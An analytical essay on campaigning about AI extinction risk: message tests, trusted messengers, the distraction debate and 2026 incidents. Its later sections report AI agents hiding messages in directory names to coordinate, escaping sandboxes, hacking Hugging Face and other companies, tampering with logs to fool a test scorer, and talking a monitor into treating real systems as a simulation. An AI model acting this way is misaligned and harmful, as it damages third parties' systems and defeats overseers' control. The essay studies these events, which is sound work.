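Experiments on other subjects suggest that content matters more than length. Costello and colleagues roughly halved the length of a chatbot's replies about conspiracy theories without weakening their effect. A single message written for the individual worked about as well as a conversation. The only change that substantially reduced the effect was telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments.

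However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed political opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. The results might differ because only the message about conspiracy theories was a reply to the reader's own reasons. If so, a campaigner could get much of the benefit of a conversation by asking people for their main objection and sending each a good answer.

The evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade is somewhat better. The Harvard results fit this claim, although the timing of the poll's familiarity question is a problem, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which voters responded more to information about candidates they knew less about. But there are fewer newcomers each year. The Observatory's researcher thought its success rates had probably fallen over time, as we would expect if more people had already heard the argument.

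No one knows how long any of these changes last. Neither the Harvard study nor the Observatory's tests included a later survey of the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed some of their participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the rise at Harvard was entirely real and faded at the same rate, about 2.5 of its 6.4 points would have remained by mid-April.

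## Extinction messages compared with messages about present harms

The talks, articles and chatbots described above all argued that AI could kill or disempower humanity. Some campaigners think it is better to start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, because most people care more about these. Others reply that a campaign about those harms would hide the real concern and win support for the wrong policies.

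### The two strategies

Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for starting with present harms. They believe that AI could cause extinction and want governments to prevent it. But they argue that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and that politicians are unlikely to take on a powerful industry while voters rank AI as a minor issue. They therefore want campaigners to make AI a higher priority for voters by focusing on jobs, children and relationships, then use the public pressure to push for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers.

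They admit that the second step could fail, since politicians might respond to a child's death only with age limits on chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder who favours the same strategy, cites the British Online Safety Act as a hopeful precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, strengthened the campaign for the act, and ministers have since extended it to other harms. But the extensions that the post describes all concern online services, and limits on training superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

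Soares makes the opposing case most fully in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky. He thinks hiding a fear of extinction behind other issues is dishonest, and that people tend to notice because arguments sound slightly wrong when the speaker considers them secondary. He also thinks it is unnecessary, since politicians have responded well to direct conversation. He argues that measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence, and that if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

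The charge of dishonesty applies to campaigners who conceal their main concern, but not to someone who worries about both jobs and extinction and mentions jobs first. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Ng would probably oppose most of these campaigns anyway, but a campaigner who hid that they cared only about extinction would have no good answer to his criticism.

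There is little evidence that direct talk works. Soares recalls an elected official who, when warned about AI-assisted terrorism, said he was more afraid of superintelligence, which might be less than three years away. Officials who talk to Soares about AI may be unusually receptive, and they aren't the audience that Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise. Soares also says he has no expertise in political strategy.

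Past campaigns don't settle the question either. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls advising that SB 1047, a California bill on safety reports by AI companies, be much more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed the bill, and a friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it was already slightly too controversial. Soares instead pointed to Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put the United States behind China in the AI race. His reasoning seems to be that politicians will keep making this complaint until someone tells them why winning the race could be fatal. Both interpretations fit the veto, and nobody can find out how a more explicit bill would have done.

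The policy argument is the strongest of the four, but its strength depends on what the campaigner wants. Someone who wants independent audits can use public anger about chatbots, because the same auditors could check for several kinds of danger. But MIRI wants to halt frontier development worldwide, and a voter angry about chatbots might be satisfied with much less.

### The Seismic message test

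Trippenbach and colleagues support their strategy with a message test. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and ranked them using MaxDiff, in which respondents repeatedly choose the most and least compelling message.

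| Theme | Result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | Especially strong among women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked more often as least compelling | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
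| Mental health | Picked more often as least compelling, mainly because of one message | Strongest among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24 |

The ranking of these particular messages is unlikely to be due to chance, because the survey showed each one about 3,500 times. In the AI Impacts survey, by comparison, only about 45 people read each argument.

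The choice of messages is a bigger source of uncertainty. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did very badly. Without it, the theme's average score would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can change a theme's place in the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, but better-written warnings about extinction might have done better than the three tested.

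Trippenbach and colleagues present their test as showing which topics drive people to act, but participants only chose between messages. Existential risk could also have come last in a MaxDiff ranking even if all six themes were persuasive. The success of the jobs theme is hard to reconcile with the focus groups, in which people saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. Because Trippenbach and colleagues advocate the strategy their test supports, an independent test would be valuable.

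In a British experiment in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the index of willingness, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to the top harm, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

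The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned for eight groups. If the final study also had eight groups of equal size, it could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in the share of people who signed. That would reveal a large gap between the best and worst themes, but it wouldn't be enough to rank themes that performed similarly. The lab also acknowledges in the proposal that a message could work in an experiment and still fail to mobilise people in practice.

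Extinction ranked last in both tests, but the top-ranked theme differed. The environment wasn't one of Seismic's six themes, and jobs did much less well in Britain. The level of public concern about an issue is also a poor guide to how well a message about it will do. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), yet relationships ranked well below jobs in the British test.

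The most mobilising message, that data centres harm the environment, may also be misleading. Ng argues that the public already thinks data centres are far worse for the environment than they are. If he is right, a campaign that relied on this fear could lose trust in the way Soares predicts.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail for psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and engage less with information unrelated to their own lives. The message test didn't measure any of these, and the paper acknowledges that no direct experimental evidence supports them in the case of AI.

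The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and lead them to defend their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a warning about extinction. This is a strong claim to rest on a theory with a mixed record. Many Labs 4, a replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, although the theory's defenders dispute how the project analysed its data.

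The explanation also fits the message test badly. Weapons of mass destruction are at least as strong a reminder of death as extinction, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality or mental health. Messages about children did better still, although people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, articles and videos about extinction raised people's estimates of the risk, which is hard to explain if most people dismiss anything that reminds them of death.

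Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps multiplying, could make a scenario such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic to people who expect steady progress. But fear of mass unemployment also depends on AI improving quickly. In a British study reported in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, nearly six in ten people agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Most of the public can evidently imagine rapid change.

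The explanation about personal relevance is more promising, since most people have worked and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But messages about children ranked second even among non-parents, and the oldest respondents, many of whom must have retired, responded strongly to messages about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents worry about their children and grandchildren. That is plausible, but if "personal" includes everything people care about, the explanation predicts very little.

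Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so nuclear war didn't feel abstract. If so, people can engage with an unprecedented catastrophe as long as they have seen something similar on a smaller scale.

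A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. The paper cites research showing that both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Another explanation is that people can't see what to do about extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a protest. But the townspeople had a particular building to oppose and a local decision to influence.

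Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so it matters which is right. Better arguments might help people who think extinction is unlikely, and a specific request might help those who feel powerless. Neither would help much with people who can't bear to think about the subject. Researchers could start to separate these groups by asking people how likely they think extinction is, and whether they think anything can be done, before showing them the messages.

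### Whether extinction headlines distract people

Some critics worry, conversely, that warnings about extinction work too well and draw attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw no headlines at all. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ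 in subject but not in style.

Existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, which wasn't significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses. The question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. This combines the belief that AI will cause harm with the belief that it could, so a higher rating isn't quite the same as a higher p(doom).

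The distraction objection predicts that the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
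| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if it happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if it happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. The third study's p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points in that study is unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. If existential headlines do make immediate harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

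Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones. This is unsurprising, because bias and misinformation already exist. People expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, so the ratings don't show that anyone considers job losses worse than extinction.

Attention is also more limited than concern. A participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, but someone with one evening a month for politics has to choose among them. Asking participants to rank the risks would be a stricter test of distraction, because one risk can move up only if another moves down. And a few headlines in a survey can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage.

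Campaigners who want to start with present harms need evidence about how messages on those harms affect concern about extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people's focus on immediate problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". The article suggests that such problems may be what leads people to worry about existential risk. If so, headlines about immediate harms should raise concern about extinction, or at least make people more receptive to a later warning. Researchers could already check whether such headlines raise concern about extinction, because Hoes and Gilardi showed them to one of their groups and published the data.

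### Distraction in institutions

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction objection as a claim mainly about institutions. According to the objection, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
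- It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on possible future systems.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to dispute one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence of a causal link between increased worry about AI and investment in it. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. They also point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the CAIS statement, as well as executives.

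The point about investment is convincing, but the one about executives is weaker, because a list of signatures doesn't show who has influence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that AI companies and their allies in Britain have held more than 530 ministerial meetings and outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1. Executives may well dominate the debate, but they might do so even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues' reply shows that the objection is unproven, not that it is wrong. Uuk works for FLI, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can assess the reasoning for themselves.

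The headline experiments can't settle this version of the objection because they surveyed people, who don't have to divide hearings or budgets between risks. A parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a regulator has a limited budget, so more time or money for one risk can mean less for another. The House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes. That is evidence that legislators worry about distraction, but not that it has happened.

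California is a small counterexample. In 2025 its legislature passed both a law on companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A proper test would compare how legislators, regulators and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent.

Transformer reports that the safety movement has long had the opposite fear, that attention to everyday concerns could push existential risk out of legislation altogether. Both fears are reasonable when a bill has room for only a few measures, but less reasonable for measures such as audits, which can cover several risks.

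### How a theme can rank last and still change beliefs

The message tests don't contradict Hoes and Gilardi. Suppose an extinction message leads eight in 100 readers to take the danger more seriously but gets only one to sign a petition, while a jobs message changes nobody's opinion but gets five to sign. The extinction message would be better at changing beliefs, and the jobs message would be better at getting people to act.

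The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest why this might happen. Their chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the petition. Many people already worry about jobs, so a message about jobs only has to prompt them to act, while a message about extinction usually has to convince people of the risk first.

Averages can also hide a small group that responds very strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves, to act. ControlAI has used the extinction argument to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. A message that has little effect on most people can therefore suit a campaign that needs some committed volunteers or a hundred legislators, but it is a poor choice for one that needs to decide an election.

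Starting with present harms can bring in allies who reject the argument about extinction. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* considers extinction risk "massively overblown" and wouldn't join a movement solely about it, but would join one about harms that are plainly visible now. Such a person might support audits and liability but would have little reason to support a worldwide halt, and might well leave on discovering that a halt was the goal all along.

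The dispute also leaves out a possible middle course, a message that starts with jobs and still states the concern about disempowerment openly. The gradual argument allows this because it begins with the replacement of workers. Seismic did not test a theme about people surviving but losing control of their future. A message linking jobs to that loss of control might appeal to some people. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, some of the people most worried about their jobs saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, and survey respondents described technological change as something that happens to them.

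### Public mood since October 2025

Opposition to AI's local effects has grown since the Seismic test. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in the month of the test and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in 2022. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that by the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having data centres near their communities.

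Fears about jobs are also widespread in Britain. Half the people in the study reported by Computing thought that job losses caused by AI would be worse for the economy than a normal recession, and one in five expected them to cause civil unrest. Without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether these fears have grown.

The evidence on public concern about loss of control is contradictory. According to the forum post, concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years in Seismic's survey. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same survey, say that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls. The figures may come from different questions, so they are not a safe basis for saying that the public has stopped worrying.

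Both message tests also predate the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI companies disclosed break-ins by their models and Coxon's warning spread widely. Extinction may still be the theme that mobilises people least, but nobody can tell from rankings made before those events.

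## Who gives the warning and what real incidents add

Most people can't check for themselves whether an AI system would seek power, so what they believe depends partly on whom they trust. Real incidents give campaigners another way to persuade, because people can accept that something happened without trusting anyone's forecast. Campaigners gained both kinds of material in 2026, when people inside AI companies gave some of the bluntest warnings so far and AI models broke into other companies' computers.

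### Expertise, motive and likeness

A warning should move a listener only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the danger is real:

strength of a warning = (chance of the warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a listener puts the chance of AI disempowerment at 10%. An executive has a 60% chance of warning about it if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, perhaps because warnings make the product sound powerful. The executive's warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to about 14%. A junior employee who would lose a lot of money by speaking out has a 20% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. The employee's warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%. The figures are invented,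 but they illustrate why a junior employee who would lose money by giving a warning can be more convincing than an executive who might benefit from it.

However, the calculation overstates the value of the employee's warning as evidence. AI companies employ thousands of people, and somebody would probably be worried enough to resign even if there were no danger. A listener would learn more from knowing what share of the staff agrees than from hearing about one resignation. Giving up money is also better evidence that the employee is sincere than that they are right.

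It matters whether a speaker shares the audience's politics, faith or occupation, because someone who does probably wants similar things, and listeners then have less reason to suspect a hidden agenda. But such a speaker rarely knows much about AI and may only be repeating what experts think.

Researchers could test how much the messenger matters by giving everyone the same text and randomly changing the name attached to it. Published experiments of this kind on AI disempowerment are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect.

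| Messenger | Reason to trust them | Reason to doubt them | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | They understand the technology. | Other scientists disagree. | An appeal to expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey, possibly because it cited a risk of only 5%. |
| Company executives | They know what their systems can do. | They profit from AI. | Their warnings convinced liberals but not conservatives in one set of focus groups. |
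| Departing or dissenting employees | They have inside knowledge and often something to lose. | They may have a grievance or want attention. | One resignation reached a huge audience, but view counts don't measure changes of mind. |
| Politicians | Their own supporters trust them. | Their opponents' supporters don't. | Largely untested |
| Religious figures | They share their audience's values and rarely have a stake in AI companies. | They seldom have technical expertise. | Largely untested |
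| Video creators | Their audiences already know them. | Campaigners pay some of them. | Their videos reach millions, which again measures attention. |

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies asked American voters about statements by prominent people with strong opinions on AI. The most popular statement favourable to AI was a hopeful one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but only 38% agreed with it and 18% disagreed. Calls for careful stewardship and outright condemnation of AI did much better. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the survey can't separate the appeal of the speaker from the appeal of the words.

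### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing the effect of changing the messenger, in dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. On 28 and 29 July 2026, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The script named all three men together, so the tests don't show whether one of them alone would have convinced conservatives.

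For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

The firm recommends a script with four steps:

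1. *Present harms*, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. *Emerging problems*, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. *Future dangers*, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens people by itself.
4. *Specific rules*, including government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more say for citizens over data centres.

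This is close to the middle course between present harms and extinction, because the script begins with familiar problems and still states the larger fear openly. Only the last of the future dangers is AI disempowerment in the strict sense.

Participants in the first round supported all six rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaigner who wants only those rules may not need the Hugging Face story. The story matters more to someone who wants people to believe in the danger, or to support a measure that makes sense only to those who believe in it.

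Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script, which did poorly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. They didn't expect AI to solve its own energy problem or to be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious considers the script's arguments weak, so a stronger case for AI might have done better.

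The tests can't show how much the incident contributed. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Dropping the executives might also have helped by itself. Separating these effects would take a randomised experiment with four versions: executives only, the incident only, both and neither.

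Engagious published no scores and doesn't say who commissioned the work, so readers can't judge whether the client hoped for a result in favour of regulation. The finding is worth testing in an experiment, but it is weaker evidence than the phrase "sizable persuasive effect" suggests.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events that led to the break-in began at OpenAI two months earlier. In May and June, the company was training several experimental models by reinforcement learning. It ran many copies of these models as separate agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

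On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and on 26 May one used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory failure in early July didn't know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed security testing.

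The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret "flag". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had rebuilt the message board by encoding messages in directory names.

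They then searched outside services for help. On 10 July an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the following days they spread through its systems. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. About 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

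Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summed up the incident, writing that the model escaped and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test "by stealing the answers". That matched the first account by OpenAI (2026), which described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. But OpenAI's August investigation found that most of the agents already had the flag, because they could work it out from code available online. They had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw, and many kept hacking in the hope of passing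 that check. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

A campaigner can still accurately say in one sentence that AI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into another company's computers to cheat. Some newspapers wrongly presented Hugging Face, the victim, as OpenAI's partner. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called the attack an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". A campaigner who repeated this mistake would make it easy for a critic to dismiss the rest of the story.

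### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Models from three other companies also broke into real systems during security tests, but those models didn't have to escape first. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left internet access open, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped on their own. CTV News reported in August that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, Irregular, and said its model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service.

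Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May, during another test run by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and found login details in public records in the other two. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini believed the websites were part of the test, stopped before doing further damage, and hadn't acted against its training.

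Anthropic examined its four incidents in more detail. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The test instructions had said there was no internet access, and the model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

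Anthropic at first accepted this reasoning and said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

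One of Anthropic's other models did stop as soon as it identified its target as real. But when researchers restarted it in the same way, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Google's statement that Gemini stopped itself would be more reassuring if Google had published a similar test.

### Which premises the incidents support

| Premise | Support from the incidents | What is missing |
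|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will outperform the best humans at most work that brings power. | Some | The incidents involve hacking, not strategy or persuasion. |
| 2. Developers will build systems that plan towards goals. | Strong | Very little. Agents worked towards an objective for days and divided the labour. |
| 3. Some systems will have goals that clash badly with what people want, and developers will fail to fix this in time. | Some | The objectives came from the tests, and there is no sign of a lasting hostile goal. |
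| 4. Those systems will seek power over people, and nothing else they value will stop them. | Some | Agents gathered access to computers, not power over people, and some models stopped. |
| 5. They will succeed, and people will have no way to regain control. | None | People ended the attacks and shut down the main model involved. |
| 6–9. Institutions will stop depending on people, resistance will fail, and the loss will be a catastrophe. | None | The incidents have no bearing on these. |

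A sceptic can reply that the models were only doing their assigned tasks. That is a good objection to calling the incidents a rebellion, but a weak one to the argument about goal-directed systems, which doesn't require a rebellion. The coffee robot disables its off switch to deliver coffee, and OpenAI's agents collected passwords and administrator rights because these seemed useful for passing a test. Some stopped their own tasks to gather access that might help the group, which is close to what one would expect from instrumental convergence.

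The objection is stronger against the second half of premise 4. Breaking into a company to pass a hacking test is very far from disempowering humanity, and developers had turned off many of the safeguards that normally restrain the models. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents went somewhat further and tried to tamper with logs so the test's scorer would accept their cheating.

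The incidents are most worrying as evidence about developers. OpenAI missed the significance of the message board for weeks, and Anthropic's testing before release hadn't led it to expect such severe misbehaviour. When Anthropic later tried a new type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's claims about a simulation fooled the monitor too. It is reasonable to conclude from this that a catastrophe is plausible, as many of Engagious's participants apparently did, but concluding that one is likely would take evidence about much more capable systems and much worse goals.

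### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after a summer of such disclosures. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. He predicted superhuman systems that could "acquire real power and resources", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His prediction is much closer to the disempowerment argument than the one-sentence CAIS statement.

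Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said similar things for years without reaching nearly as large an audience. Coxon's inside knowledge may explain the difference, but so may the recent break-ins, help with publicity or luck. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. That omission could limit the effect of even a very popular warning. In British dial tests of five policy messages about AI, *UK Compass* found that the strongest named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done.

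The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A listener might ask why he still works there, but a company gains little from a senior researcher admitting that it lacks a plan.

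Later that week, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company. AI companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would eventually seek a global agreement. He isn't asking for a halt, and he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

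Some of his description of the incident is too dramatic. He calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", but OpenAI describes agents that also got in each other's way, including some that ignored requests to pause. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. That would count against the claim that AI systems have a survival instinct, but not against the theory of instrumental convergence, in which staying in operation is useful only as a means to a goal.

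Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea and soon called fears of extinction a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Engagious had tested its script on conservatives before Trump's hoax remark. The script might now do worse with them, since many may trust Trump more than any AI company.

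### Whether company warnings are marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, which strengthened the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common interpretations, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had written that an earlier essay by Amodei "reads as a positioning statement". In a Politico poll taken that week, only about half of Americans thought the AI leaders believed their own warnings.

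Coxon answered this charge directly. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic equity, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This deals with the financial motive, though it doesn't rule out a wish for attention.

The charge that stories about uncontrolled AI serve as advertising is least convincing for the break-ins. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, and outside investigators later examined what the agents did. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was among the last of the leading companies to reveal such a lapse. Its incident took place in May, and Irregular told the affected companies about the problem in late July. The public learned of Google's incident only in September, from *The Wall Street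 Journal*, and Google said it hadn't needed to announce it. Google would probably have announced the incident itself if such stories were good advertising.

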